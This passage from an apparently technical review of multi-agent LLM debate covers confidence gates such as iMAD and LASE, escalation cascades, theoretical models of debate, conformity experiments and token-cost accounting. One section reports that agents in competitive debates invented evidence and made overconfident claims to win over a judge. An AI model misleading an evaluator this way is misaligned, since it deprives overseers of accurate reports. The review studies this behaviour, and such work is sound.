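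Even so, the gate was much more likely to start a debate on a wrong answer if debate would correct it. On MedQA, it did so for 60 per cent of the wrong answers that debate would correct and 9 per cent of the others. On ScienceQA, the figures were 72 per cent and zero. Fan and colleagues argue that this is because hesitant wrong answers are open to correction, while coherent but mistaken arguments tend to survive a debate.

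The gate seems to detect answers that a debate is likely to change, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong. On MedQA, it started debates on 26 per cent of the right answers that debate would corrupt, compared with 5 per cent of the right answers that debate would leave alone. This worked well because unstable answers were more often wrong than right. The same gate could do harm with agents that abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

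A developer can train a gate to start a debate only when it is likely to correct the answer, but this takes a lot of computation because the developer has to run a debate on every training question and few debates produce a correction. Hu and colleagues tried it on MuSiQue, labelling as worth debating only the 47 questions on which debate had corrected Llama 3.1 8B's vote. One gate trained on these labels reached 42.3 per cent accuracy and a more flexible one reached 40.3, while a simple rule that started a debate only when all three votes differed reached 45.0. The trained gates probably overfitted the small sample. They also used only the votes and the lengths of the question and passages, so a gate that reads the agent's wording might do better with the same labels.

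Hu and colleagues also tested self-criticism as a signal. They gave Llama 3.1 8B its own answer on the 127 questions where its three votes had been unanimous, asked for one reason why it might be wrong, and told it to keep or change the answer. The model changed all 127 answers, including 66 that had been right, so a gate based on that decision would be useless because it would treat every question the same way. The prompt may have caused this by requiring a reason for doubt first. iMAD also requires the model to give an objection, but it measures how the objection is written instead of relying on whether the model changes its answer.

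### LASE: the least certain token in the answer

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, return to token probabilities but avoid DOWN's averaging. Their system, LASE, ignores the reasoning and looks only at the tokens of the final answer. It records two numbers:

- the lowest probability that the model gave to any token it wrote in the answer
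- the highest entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at any position in the answer.

Low probability or high entropy marks the answer as uncertain, and either one seems to be enough, judging by how often the gate opens at different settings. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, the entropy is 0.50 nats, so an entropy limit of 0.5 already catches most answers with a token below 80 per cent. If either condition is enough, moving the probability threshold should make little difference below 80 per cent and a large difference above it.

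Yoa and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on MATH-500 with the entropy limit at 0.5. The gate triggered a debate on 21.4 per cent of questions at a probability threshold of 50 per cent, 22.6 per cent at a threshold of 80 per cent, and 42.8 per cent at a threshold of 95 per cent. If the gate required both the entropy and probability conditions to hold, raising the threshold from 80 to 95 per cent should have added few questions.

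When the gate opens, LASE does not start a debate among equals. The first agent stays in charge as the leader and hears from one helper at a time:

1. A devil's advocate attacks the solution, and the leader revises it.
2. If the new answer is still uncertain, a collaborator offers hints, and the leader revises again.
3. If it is still uncertain, an "expert" explains which idea the leader is missing.

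The process stops as soon as the answer passes the gate. The prompts forbid all three helpers to give the final answer. In these tests, the leader and helpers were the same model with different prompts and temperatures.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent, with thousands of tokens per question in brackets.

| Model | Single answer | Vote over seven | Debate, three agents | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
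| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0 (0.7) | 86.4 (5.2) | 74.8 (11.8) | 87.2 (1.1) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73.0 (1.0) | 73.8 (7.3) | 73.8 (16.1) | 74.2 (1.8) |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.7 (0.6) | 31.8 (4.0) | 24.1 (8.8) | 32.9 (2.8) |

LASE's clearest benefit is a reduction in tokens. It was about as accurate as a vote over seven answers but used between a fifth and seven tenths as many tokens. It beat the vote by only four questions out of 500 with Gemini and two with GPT-4.1 mini. The reduction in tokens was smallest with Llama because a weaker model is unsure more often.

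GPT-4.1 mini scored 73.0 per cent on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard problems, but 79.8 per cent on a set containing only the hardest ones. This is odd, because one would expect a lower score on the hard set, and Gemini did score much lower there. Errors in extracting or scoring GPT-4.1 mini's answers could explain the discrepancy, and they would make its small gain from LASE hard to interpret.

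### Confident answers that are wrong

Yoa and colleagues checked their uncertainty signals on 2,000 answers to MATH-500 problems, from two runs each of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. When every token in the final answer had a probability of at least 99 per cent, 85.5 per cent of answers were right. That share fell to 50.9 per cent when the lowest token probability was under 50 per cent, and to 30.4 per cent when the entropy was above 1.0.

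The signals therefore rank answers usefully, but 14.5 per cent of the most confident answers were still wrong, and no threshold up to 99 per cent would flag them. One likely reason is that the model often states the result in its reasoning before it writes its final answer. It can then copy "42" from the line above with high confidence, even if that line is wrong.

At the setting that matches the paper's main result, GPT-4.1 mini's gate sent 22.6 per cent of questions to a helper. The model alone was wrong on 27 per cent. As a rough estimate, if half of the uncertain answers were wrong, the gate sent errors to a helper on about 11 per cent of all questions and accepted errors on about 16 per cent.

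Yoa and colleagues accept this as a deliberate trade-off. They say that a confident model tends to resist criticism and that helpers built on the same model often share its mistake, so forcing a discussion would not be worthwhile. They also describe failures that occur after the gate has correctly started a debate. Sometimes the devil's advocate finds the flaw and the leader admits it but cannot do the algebra needed to fix it.

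### What LASE's theorem assumes

Yoa and colleagues also offer a proof that selective debate improves accuracy. If u is the share of questions on which the leader is unsure, their theorem states that

accuracy of LASE ≥ accuracy of the leader alone + uρδ.

The constants ρ and δ come from three assumptions about the unsure questions:

1. With a probability of at least ρ, a helper's message supports the right answer. The paper calls such a message a "correct seed", a term from an earlier theory of debate.
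2. When the leader reads such a message, its accuracy is at least δ higher than it would have been alone.
3. When no helper sends one, the leader does at least as well on average as it would have done alone.

The proof takes a few lines. Let a be the leader's own accuracy on the unsure questions. After hearing from helpers, its accuracy is at least

ρ(a + δ) + (1 − ρ)a = a + ρδ.

Nothing changes on the other questions, so the overall gain is at least u times ρδ. The algebra is correct, but it does little more than average the assumed gains. If helpers sometimes improve the leader's answer and never make it worse on average, consulting them helps. The theorem cannot show whether real helpers meet those conditions.

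The third assumption is the most doubtful. About half of the answers with a low-probability token were right, and LASE's first helper has instructions to attack whatever it receives. Such attacks could easily talk the leader out of a right answer. If the leader's accuracy falls by η when no helper supports the right answer, the gain becomes

u(ρδ − (1 − ρ)η).

Suppose helpers support the right answer 30 per cent of the time, and raise accuracy by 20 points when they do but lower it by 10 points otherwise. Then the expected gain, ρδ, is 6 points and the expected loss is 7 points, so selective debate makes the system slightly worse.

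The first assumption also fits the system only loosely, since the helpers may not state an answer at all. Yoa and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect seed is an idealisation, and suggest that criticism can have the same effect by pushing the leader to find its own mistake. That may be true, but only experiments with models can settle it.

In their experiments, GPT-4.1 mini gained 1.2 points from consulting helpers on 22.6 per cent of questions, a net improvement of about 5 points on those questions. If the theorem's assumptions hold, ρδ is at most about 5 points. Consulting helpers on 42.8 per cent of questions raised accuracy to 75.1 per cent, again a gain of about 5 points on the questions sent to helpers, and raised average token use from 1.8 to 3.1 thousand.

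### Debate before a larger model or a person

A system that is unsure of an answer can also pass the question to a stronger model, an arrangement called a *cascade*. *CascadeDebate* (2026) has cheaper agents debate the question first, and the system passes it to a larger model or a person only if the debate does not settle it.

Whether the extra stage saves money depends on how many questions it settles. If a debate costs d, escalation costs e, and the debate settles a share r of the uncertain questions, the average cost is d + (1 − r)e. That is less than e only when

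r > d / e.

If one call to the small model costs 1 unit, a debate costs about 5. When the larger model costs 20 units, debating saves money only if it settles more than a quarter of the questions. When the larger model costs 5 units or less, debating can't save money. If the next step is a person whose time costs 1,000 units, the debate needs to settle only more than one question in 200.

This calculation assumes that the system can tell when a debate has settled a question correctly. In Nguyen and colleagues' medical tests, agreement after a consultation was a weak sign that the answer was right. A cascade that stops whenever its cheaper agents agree could keep many wrong answers from reaching the model or person who would have corrected them. Stopping early is worthwhile only if the savings from fewer escalations outweigh the harm from those extra errors.

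The threshold for leaving each stage also matters. Bouchard notes in *Is Escalation Worth It?* that most cascades use a threshold found by experiment. Adding a debate creates one more threshold to set.

### Escalating before the answer is finished

All these gates wait for a complete first answer. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, describes a system that can stop a small model partway through and hand the question to a larger one. After each token, it updates an estimate B of the chance that the finished answer will be right. A simple version of the rule escalates when

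B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

Here q is the chance that the larger model is right, γ is the penalty for handing over, L is the penalty for a wrong answer, κ is the penalty for each further token, and T − t is the number of tokens still to come. If q is 90 per cent and γ is 15 per cent of L, the threshold at the end of the answer is 75 per cent. It is higher earlier in the answer because each remaining token adds to the penalty for continuing.

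This simple rule does not account for the value of waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, it escalated 68 per cent of questions and reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, while a rule that did account for it escalated only 40 per cent and reached 96.0 per cent.

Shaikh then tested a simpler version with a fixed threshold on 257 short programming tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The small model alone solved 62.3 per cent of the tasks and the large one 80.9 per cent. The system escalated 37 per cent of tasks, after the small model had written an average of 29 per cent of its answer. It solved 74.7 per cent overall and generated about as many tokens as the small model alone. A system that waited for complete answers needed 1.41 times as many tokens to reach about the same accuracy.

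The token count understates the compute this requires, because a token from the large model counts the same as one from a model less than a quarter of its size. The count also leaves out the text the large model has to read.

Stopping early also means deciding on weaker evidence. The AUROC of Shaikh's estimate was 51 at the start of an answer, close to guessing, and rose to 76 by the end. Midway through many answers, confident but wrong code looked more certain than correct solutions to hard tasks. Shaikh concludes that confident errors are the main limit on the method and a better-calibrated estimate would help more than a more elaborate rule.

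A debate gate could use the same idea, but it would probably save less, because agents in a debate need a finished answer to criticise, while a larger model can start again from the question.

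## What a debate round does to a disputed question

A debate started by a gate improves the final vote only if agents tend to move towards the right answer and enough of them move to change the majority. Of two mathematical models of debate, one predicts a tendency towards the right answer and the other does not.

### Why debate might gain nothing on average

Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. It then reads a round of answers, including its own, and adds 1 to each answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

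Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one. Each agent is right with a probability of 3/5, or 0.6, so on average three of the five answers are right. Adding three right answers and two wrong ones gives each agent a new probability of

(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6,

the same as before.

A single debate can still raise or lower the agents' probability of being right. In about 34 per cent of debates, four or five agents start with the right answer, and each agent's probability of being right rises to 0.7 or 0.8. In about 32 per cent, at most two agents start with the right answer, and the probability falls to 0.5 or lower. These gains and losses cancel out on average. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a *martingale*. The usual example is a gambler's money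 in a series of fair bets.

The martingale result applies to each agent's accuracy, but the majority vote can become less accurate after the exchange. Before it, the five agents err independently, and their majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time. Afterwards they all hold the same belief, so an unlucky first round misleads them all. If they answer again and vote, the majority is right 66.7 per cent of the time.

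The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents who all read one another, but not for agents of different ability. If an agent that weights the right and wrong answers 2 to 3 debates one that weights them 4 to 1, the weaker agent's expected accuracy rises from 40 to 46 per cent, the stronger agent's falls from 80 to 74, and their average stays at 60.

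A more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a careful proof counts no more than a wild guess. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) relaxes this by having agents weight answers by confidence. If agents are more confident in right answers, their beliefs drift towards the truth. In the example, if each right answer adds a weight of 1.2 and each wrong one 0.8, a round with three right answers and two wrong ones raises each agent's probability of being right from 60 to 65 per cent. In this model, more diverse agents improve the chance of success at the start but do not create such a drift.

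In Choi and colleagues' tests with five copies of a small model, the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the martingale result predicts, but the accuracy of their vote fell. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote's accuracy averaged 76.9 per cent across seven tests before any exchange, 73.8 per cent after two exchanges and 70.5 per cent after five. On simple arithmetic, it dropped from 99 to 76 per cent after two exchanges, below the 81 per cent that a single agent scored.

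They also used the answer key to make each agent keep a right answer for the rest of the debate once it had given one. Average accuracy after five exchanges was 82.9 per cent, six points above a plain vote. Some of that gain is luck, because an agent that keeps guessing needs to be right only once. Two versions that need no answer key pushed agents towards the previous round's majority. With two exchanges, both averaged about 76.3 per cent, slightly less than the plain vote.

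### How one right answer could spread

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that agents respond to arguments. In their model, each agent is unsure how to interpret the question, for example whether a word problem asks for a total or a remainder. The agent treats every reply as evidence about the right interpretation and updates its belief with Bayes' rule.

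Suppose an agent gives the right interpretation a probability of 40 per cent, and a peer sends a reply that is three times as likely under the right interpretation as under the wrong one. The odds change from 40:60 to 120:60, so the agent's belief in the right interpretation rises to 67 per cent. LASE's theorem relies on such a "correct seed", a reply that fits the right interpretation better than it fits any other.

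The theory makes several assumptions:

- The right interpretation makes a right answer more likely than any other interpretation does.
- The question itself is most probable under the right interpretation.
- No agent rules out any interpretation from the start.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' replies are independent.
- At least one of the first replies is a correct seed.

It is hard to defend the assumption that copies of one model are independent, because they share many mistakes. It is even harder after the copies have read one another's replies. Hu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared bias would violate the assumption.

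Their first theorem states that a group with a correct seed will answer more accurately in the next round than a group without one. The published proof works only if the other replies are the same in both groups. In the example, suppose two more peers send misleading replies, each twice as likely under the wrong interpretation as under the right one. The odds of the right interpretation fall from 120:60 to 30:60, and the agent ends with a belief of 33 per cent, lower than the 40 per cent it started with, even though it also received one good argument.

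According to their second theorem, debate is more accurate than a vote over the first answers. But the proof treats the vote's accuracy as almost equal to the average agent's, which leaves out the main benefit of voting. If seven independent agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 87 per cent of the time, so a debate could raise every agent's accuracy to 80 per cent and still do worse than the vote it replaced.

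The experiments gave mixed results. Groups of seven copies of a model judged answers on six benchmarks, either by voting or by debating for up to ten rounds. Debate did better than voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, worse in six and the same in one. The differences ranged from a gain of 4.1 points to a loss of 7.8, and most were smaller than the margins of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only proprietary model tested, gained from debate on all six benchmarks. Debate had an advantage in the comparison because it could use many more answers per question than the seven used in voting.

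Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theories are compatible because they describe different situations. Debate is neutral when similar agents pool their answers, and it helps when some reply carries a stronger signal than the rest. Whether right replies influence real models more than wrong ones do is a factual question that neither proof can settle.

### Stopping when the answers settle

Hu, Tan and colleagues also developed a rule for ending debates early. After each round, they count how many of the seven judges are right on each benchmark question. They fit these counts with a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, which can have one peak near zero and another near seven. The fit estimates how the judges' accuracy varies across questions.

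The rule compares each round's estimate with the previous one using the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose the judges' accuracy is below one half on 40 per cent of questions after one round and on 43 per cent after the next. If the gap is no larger at any other accuracy level, the statistic is 0.03. Debate stops once the statistic has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

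This stopping rule ended debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one point compared with running all ten. But it needs an answer key and a whole set of questions, so a developer could use it to choose the number of rounds for a type of task, but not to detect when a particular debate has settled. A stable result can also be wrong. By the second round on JudgeBench, a test of how well models judge replies, the judges were mostly either all right or all wrong.

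### Reconsidering without a debate

Some agents would change their answers even if nobody argued with them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* measures how much of a debate's effect comes from answering again. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on 1,048. The analysis covers the 1,040 disputed questions with complete records, or 5,200 agent-question pairs.

Each agent answered every disputed question again under three conditions, always starting from its own first answer. Agents changed 37 per cent of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47 per cent when they saw the other agents' answers, and 51 per cent when they saw the other agents' answers and reasoning.

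The table sorts the changes by the minimum needed to produce them. The second row covers agents that kept their answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer when they saw it. The third covers agents that switched only after reading the peer's reasoning.

| What produced the change | Changes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
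| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning too | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Reconsidering alone produced a net gain of 275 right answers. Among the agents that kept their answers at that stage, seeing peers' answers added 54 right answers. Among those that still kept their answers, seeing peers' reasoning reduced the number of right answers by 20.

The next table shows accuracy on all 4,900 questions. Questions with unanimous answers never got a second round, so the last three rows describe systems that debate only when agents disagree.

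| Procedure | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75.13 | 700 |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Reconsider alone, then vote | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| See peers' answers, then vote | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Full debate, then vote | 77.35 | 7,019 |

Full debate used 57 per cent more tokens than reconsideration and was no more accurate. Excluding the first answers, which both procedures need, debate's second round used 3.6 times as many tokens as reconsideration's. The majority answer was right only with debate on 107 questions and only with reconsideration on 107 others.

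On disputed questions, individual agents were right 45.9 per cent of the time after a full debate, compared with 42.2 per cent after reconsidering alone. But higher individual accuracy improves a majority vote only when it changes the majority answer. If three of five agents are already right and debate persuades the other two, average accuracy rises from 60 to 100 per cent, but the result of the vote stays the same.

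The benefit of reconsidering may depend on the wording of the prompt. In a separate test on GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7 per cent when told to reconsider. The benefit also depends on the model. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent. When Qwen3-Plus could see what its peers had chosen, it changed 48 per cent. To find out what debate adds, a developer therefore has to measure the effect of reconsidering alone for the model in question.

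### Whether a right answer is available, and whether it spreads

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* reports 1,811 cases in which an agent started with a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone. In 49 per cent of these cases, the agent could not have learned the right answer from its four peers because none of them had it. A majority of the peers had it in only 11 per cent.

Wrong agents with at least one right peer were somewhat more likely to adopt the right answer than right agents were to adopt a wrong one, after adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. The rates were 33 and 24 per cent when agents saw only their peers' answers, and 40 and 32 per cent when they saw the full reasoning. GPT-4o therefore favoured right answers more than the martingale model assumes. Reading the reasoning made agents more likely to change in both directions but hardly affected the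 gap between the two rates.

A constructed experiment tested how many right peers an agent needs. The researchers took 250 questions that an agent had persistently answered wrong and showed it four peer answers without reasoning. The agent then answered correctly 5.6 per cent of the time when no peer was right, 14.0 per cent when one was, 61.2 per cent when two were and 89.2 per cent when three were. A single right answer helped, as the correct-seed theory predicts, but it was usually not enough against three peers who agreed on a wrong answer.

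An agent that is alone in having the right answer is also likely to give it up. In 98 such cases, the agent switched to a peer's wrong answer 68 per cent of the time after seeing only the peers' answers, and 96 per cent of the time after reading their reasoning. Lone dissenters in Nguyen and colleagues' medical consultations gave way similarly. A full debate can therefore eliminate the correct answer that made the debate worth holding.

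Wrong reasoning can be persuasive on its own. In 500 selected cases, the researchers assigned an agent the right answer and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
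| General text that did not solve the question | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

These rates are higher than an ordinary debate would produce, because the questions were chosen from those on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. That selection may also explain why the other two models look more resistant. Still, a specific wrong argument persuaded all three models more than any other option did, so a model can't reliably tell good answers from bad ones by reading a peer's reasoning.

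### Debate against isolated self-correction

*The Cost of Consensus* reports a similar comparison with smaller models, larger groups and more rounds. Ten copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy received the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each copy received only its own previous reply. In a third condition, each copy received reasoning about unrelated problems, to separate the effect of relevant arguments from that of a longer prompt.

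The tests were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in grade-school math problems with large and unusual ones, and a set of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table shows the accuracy of the final vote in per cent and, in brackets, the number of tokens per question in thousands.

| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
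| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 (18.2) | 63.2 (13.4) | 61.0 (5.4) |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 (23.8) | 31.3 (21.3) | 48.3 (10.7) |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 (17.8) | 40.3 (15.4) | 41.0 (5.3) |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 (17.4) | 65.0 (14.1) | 66.7 (6.2) |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 (28.6) | 65.3 (21.7) | 65.3 (12.8) |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 (18.7) | 43.7 (15.5) | 47.7 (7.0) |

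Self-correction beat debate in all six settings and used between a third and a half as many tokens, although both differences for Llama could be due to chance. Unrelated reasoning also beat real debate in five of the six, but this is weaker evidence against debate, because worked solutions to other problems may have given the models a useful method or format.

Debate did the most harm to Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents abandoned 70 per cent of their right answers and corrected only 11 per cent of their wrong ones. On the MMLU questions, Qwen agents corrected 19 per cent of their wrong answers and abandoned 13 per cent of their right ones. These changes nearly cancelled out because a single Qwen agent got more than half of the questions right before debate.

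The agents often outvoted a right answer. On 5.7 to 32.3 per cent of all questions, depending on the model and the test, the vote after debate was wrong although at least one of the ten agents was right. A better debate might not fix all of these errors, since some right answers to multiple-choice questions may have been lucky guesses. Limiting each agent to two peers reduced conformity a little in tests with Qwen, but debate still did no better than self-correction.

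The design may also have put debate at a disadvantage. Agents saw only about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which may have been too little to expose a mistake in a long calculation. On GSM-Hard, a single Qwen agent scored 25.6 per cent, compared with 61.0 per cent after ten agents had each revised their answers alone and then voted. Replies there were limited to 350 tokens, so some of the benefit of revising may have come from a second chance to finish. The results apply to identical small models without assigned roles, the setting in which the martingale result predicts no average gain.

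### Where debate has helped

The strongest recent evidence for debate comes from a different kind of task, finding errors in another model's work. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, paired different models and asked them whether replies written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. The replies were mathematics problems that had to meet a list of requirements, checks of claims against evidence, or judgments about whether a question was answerable.

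Different models missed different errors. A perfect judge choosing between two models' verdicts would have removed 18 to 77 per cent of the better model's mistakes, depending on the pair and the task. A debate could in principle remove some of these mistakes by bringing out evidence that one model had overlooked.

The researchers compared three sets of instructions. In competitive debate, each agent defends an assigned verdict and tries to convince a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, agents revise their verdicts towards agreement. In ColMAD, the researchers' own method, agents add missing evidence, accept good points from the other side and list weaknesses in their own claims. Software checks that each quotation matches the source exactly, and a judge reads the transcript and decides. ColMAD also has a gate that skips the debate when the two initial verdicts agree.

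Scores are on the *F2* scale, which combines the share of flagged replies that really contain an error (precision) with the share of errors found (recall):

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

The score gives recall more weight than precision, so a detector with 70 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall scores 89, while one with those figures reversed scores 74. The table shows averages over ten runs.

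| First agent, also the judge | Second agent | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

ColMAD beat the better single model by 2.6 and 2.1 points when the two models were of similar strength. Paired with Mistral Small, which scored only 62.4 alone, GPT-4o mini did 1.5 points worse than it did alone, and Llama did 2.5 points better.

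Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain. ColMAD used about 14,700 tokens per reply and scored higher than 14 samples from either GPT-4o mini or Llama. It also beat a vote over repeated samples from both models, even when the vote used 28 calls.

Some of the gain may come from flagging more replies, since F2 gives recall more weight than precision. In a single run with GPT-4o mini and Llama, ColMAD raised F2 by 4.1 points but raised F1, which weights the two equally, by only 1.4. Consensus-seeking debate had almost the same F1 as ColMAD in that run. ColMAD's advantage is therefore clearest for a user who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss an error.

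Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to incentives. An agent whose goal is to win has a reason to mislead the judge, and their transcripts of competitive debates contain invented evidence and overconfident claims. An agent whose goal is agreement may drop an objection that would have changed the verdict. In the consensus-seeking debates, which side won a dispute had little to do with which side was right, much as the martingale model would predict. An independent rater found the largest share of supported claims in ColMAD's transcripts.

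They also prove that collaborative debate cannot make a judge less accurate, but the proof assumes an ideal judge that ignores worthless messages and agents that try to be informative. Prompting models to behave this way does not guarantee that they will.

Outside error detection, the benefits were less consistent. With Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ColMAD did not beat repeated sampling from Qwen on GSM8K. With a budget of 16 calls, it solved six of 30 AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with four for Qwen alone, but it solved only three with smaller budgets. It did much better on harmful requests, where attacks succeeded at most 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with at least 9.9 per cent for either model alone. One agent's objection may be enough to stop a harmful reply, but an agent still has to find the solution to a mathematics problem.

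### What a gate should look for

With five agents, what a debate can achieve depends mainly on how many of them start with the right answer.

| Agents with the right answer | First vote | What debate can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | Help only if an agent finds a new answer |
| One or two | Usually wrong | Help by spreading an answer that is already there |
| Three or four | Right | Leave the vote alone or make it wrong |
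| Five | Right | Leave the vote alone or make it wrong |

The best candidates for debate are in the second row, where a right answer is present but outvoted. A disagreement gate selects these questions, because a group with one or two right answers can't be unanimous. But disagreement shows only that at least one agent is wrong, not that the majority is, so the gate also selects every question in the third row, and those in the first row on which the agents give different wrong answers. In Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi's test of Llama 3.1 8B, debate corrected fewer than a fifth of the split votes.

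A gate could send fewer questions to debate by having agents first reconsider alone, then starting a debate only if they still disagree. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, reconsidering alone raised vote accuracy as much as debate did, with much less compute. The paper did not test this sequence, and it might fail with a model that changes its answers as readily as Qwen3-Plus.

A gate can recognise a correct minority only if it has evidence other than the vote count. It could run the competing programs, recalculate a disputed step or check whether a quotation appears in the source. If the minority answer passes such a check and the majority answer fails, that is a much better reason for a debate than a split vote alone. Sometimes the check will settle the question without a debate.

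Deciding when to debate requires predicting whether answers will improve, not just whether agents will change them. iMAD's gate tended to select unstable answers, which debate can corrupt as well as correct. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* reports a similar problem. A classifier using information from the first round predicted whether an agent would adopt a peer's answer with an AUROC of 80, but one trained on the same kind of information to predict harmful changes from right to wrong reached only 66.

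The researchers then prompted the 20 per cent of agents most likely to change their answers to think independently. This stopped some agents from abandoning right answers but stopped others from correcting wrong ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve. When the researchers instead used the answer key to select agents that were right and at high risk of being misled, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy in that group by 14.6 points.

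## Accuracy gained for the computation spent

A gate is worth having only if the extra correct answers justify the tokens used, and if spending those tokens another way would not improve accuracy more.

### The accounting

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers. Suppose that debating every question would correct a share c of all answers and corrupt a share k. If a gate catches a fraction h of those corrections and lets through a fraction f of the corruptions, the accuracy of the whole system is

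a + hc − fk.

If a first answer costs t tokens, a debate costs d more, and the gate sends a share s of questions to debate, the average cost is

t + sd.

In Fan and colleagues' GSM8K results, Gemini 2.0 Flash alone answered 71.3 per cent of questions correctly, using 618 tokens per question. Debate changed 19.1 per cent of all answers from wrong to right and 14.0 per cent from right to wrong. It used 3,446 tokens per question, counted here as additional to the 618. Debating every question therefore gives an accuracy of 71.3 + 19.1 − 14.0 = 76.4 per cent. A perfect gate, which triggers debate only when it would correct the answer, would give 90.4 per cent for an average of 618 + 0.191 × 3,446, or about 1,280 tokens per question.

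A more realistic gate might trigger debate on 60 per cent of the questions where debate would correct a wrong answer and 20 per cent of those where it would corrupt a right one, for an accuracy of about 80 per cent. The computation it uses also depends on how often it triggers debate on the other 66.9 per cent of questions, where debate does not change whether the answer is right. The table assumes that both imperfect gates trigger debate on a fifth of those.

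| Gate | Questions debated (%) | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question | Added tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never debates | 0 | 71.3 | 618 | – |
| Always debates | 100 | 76.4 | 4,064 | 67,600 |
| Picks 30% at random | 30 | 72.8 | 1,650 | 67,600 |
| Catches 60% of corrections, lets through 60% of corruptions | 33 | 74.4 | 1,760 | 37,400 |
| Catches 60% of corrections, lets through 20% of corruptions | 28 | 80.0 | 1,570 | 11,000 |
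| Debates every wrong answer and no right one | 29 | 90.4 | 1,610 | 5,200 |
| Perfect | 19 | 90.4 | 1,280 | 3,400 |

The gate with the 80 per cent result misses corrections worth 7.6 points of accuracy but avoids corruptions worth 11.2, so it is more accurate than debating every question. A gate that detects unstable answers but not whether debate will correct or corrupt them is less accurate than debating every question, though it uses much less computation.

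iMAD's actual gate caught 85 per cent of the corrections and let through 19 per cent of the corruptions. Its average of 1,025 tokens is lower than the formula predicts, so the debates it started must have added fewer than 3,446 tokens each. On OKVQA, where debate changed far fewer answers, debating every question would cost about 520,000 tokens per extra right answer.

### What a right answer has to be worth

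If a right answer is worth V more than a wrong one, and a token costs π, the debates pay for themselves when

V(hc − fk) > πsd.

At $10 per million tokens, each extra right answer in the GSM8K example costs 68 cents if the system always debates and 11 cents with the 80 per cent gate. If a right answer is worth 50 cents, only the gate is worthwhile, and if it is worth 5 cents, neither approach is.

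If a right answer is worth $1, always debating would beat never debating. But a developer who has the gate should still not debate the questions it holds back, because debate would make more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Raising the value of a right answer justifies more debates only where debate is expected to correct more answers than it spoils.

Hu and colleagues found such a boundary on MuSiQue. When Llama 3.1 8B gave three different answers, debate corrected 16 answers and corrupted 2. When the vote split two to one, it corrected 14 and corrupted 17. Debating only the three-way splits gave 135 right answers out of 300 and took fewer than half as many debates as debating every split, which gave 132. Ministral 3 8B showed the same pattern, with 14 corrections and 9 corruptions on three-way splits, and 8 corrections and 16 corruptions on two-to-one splits.

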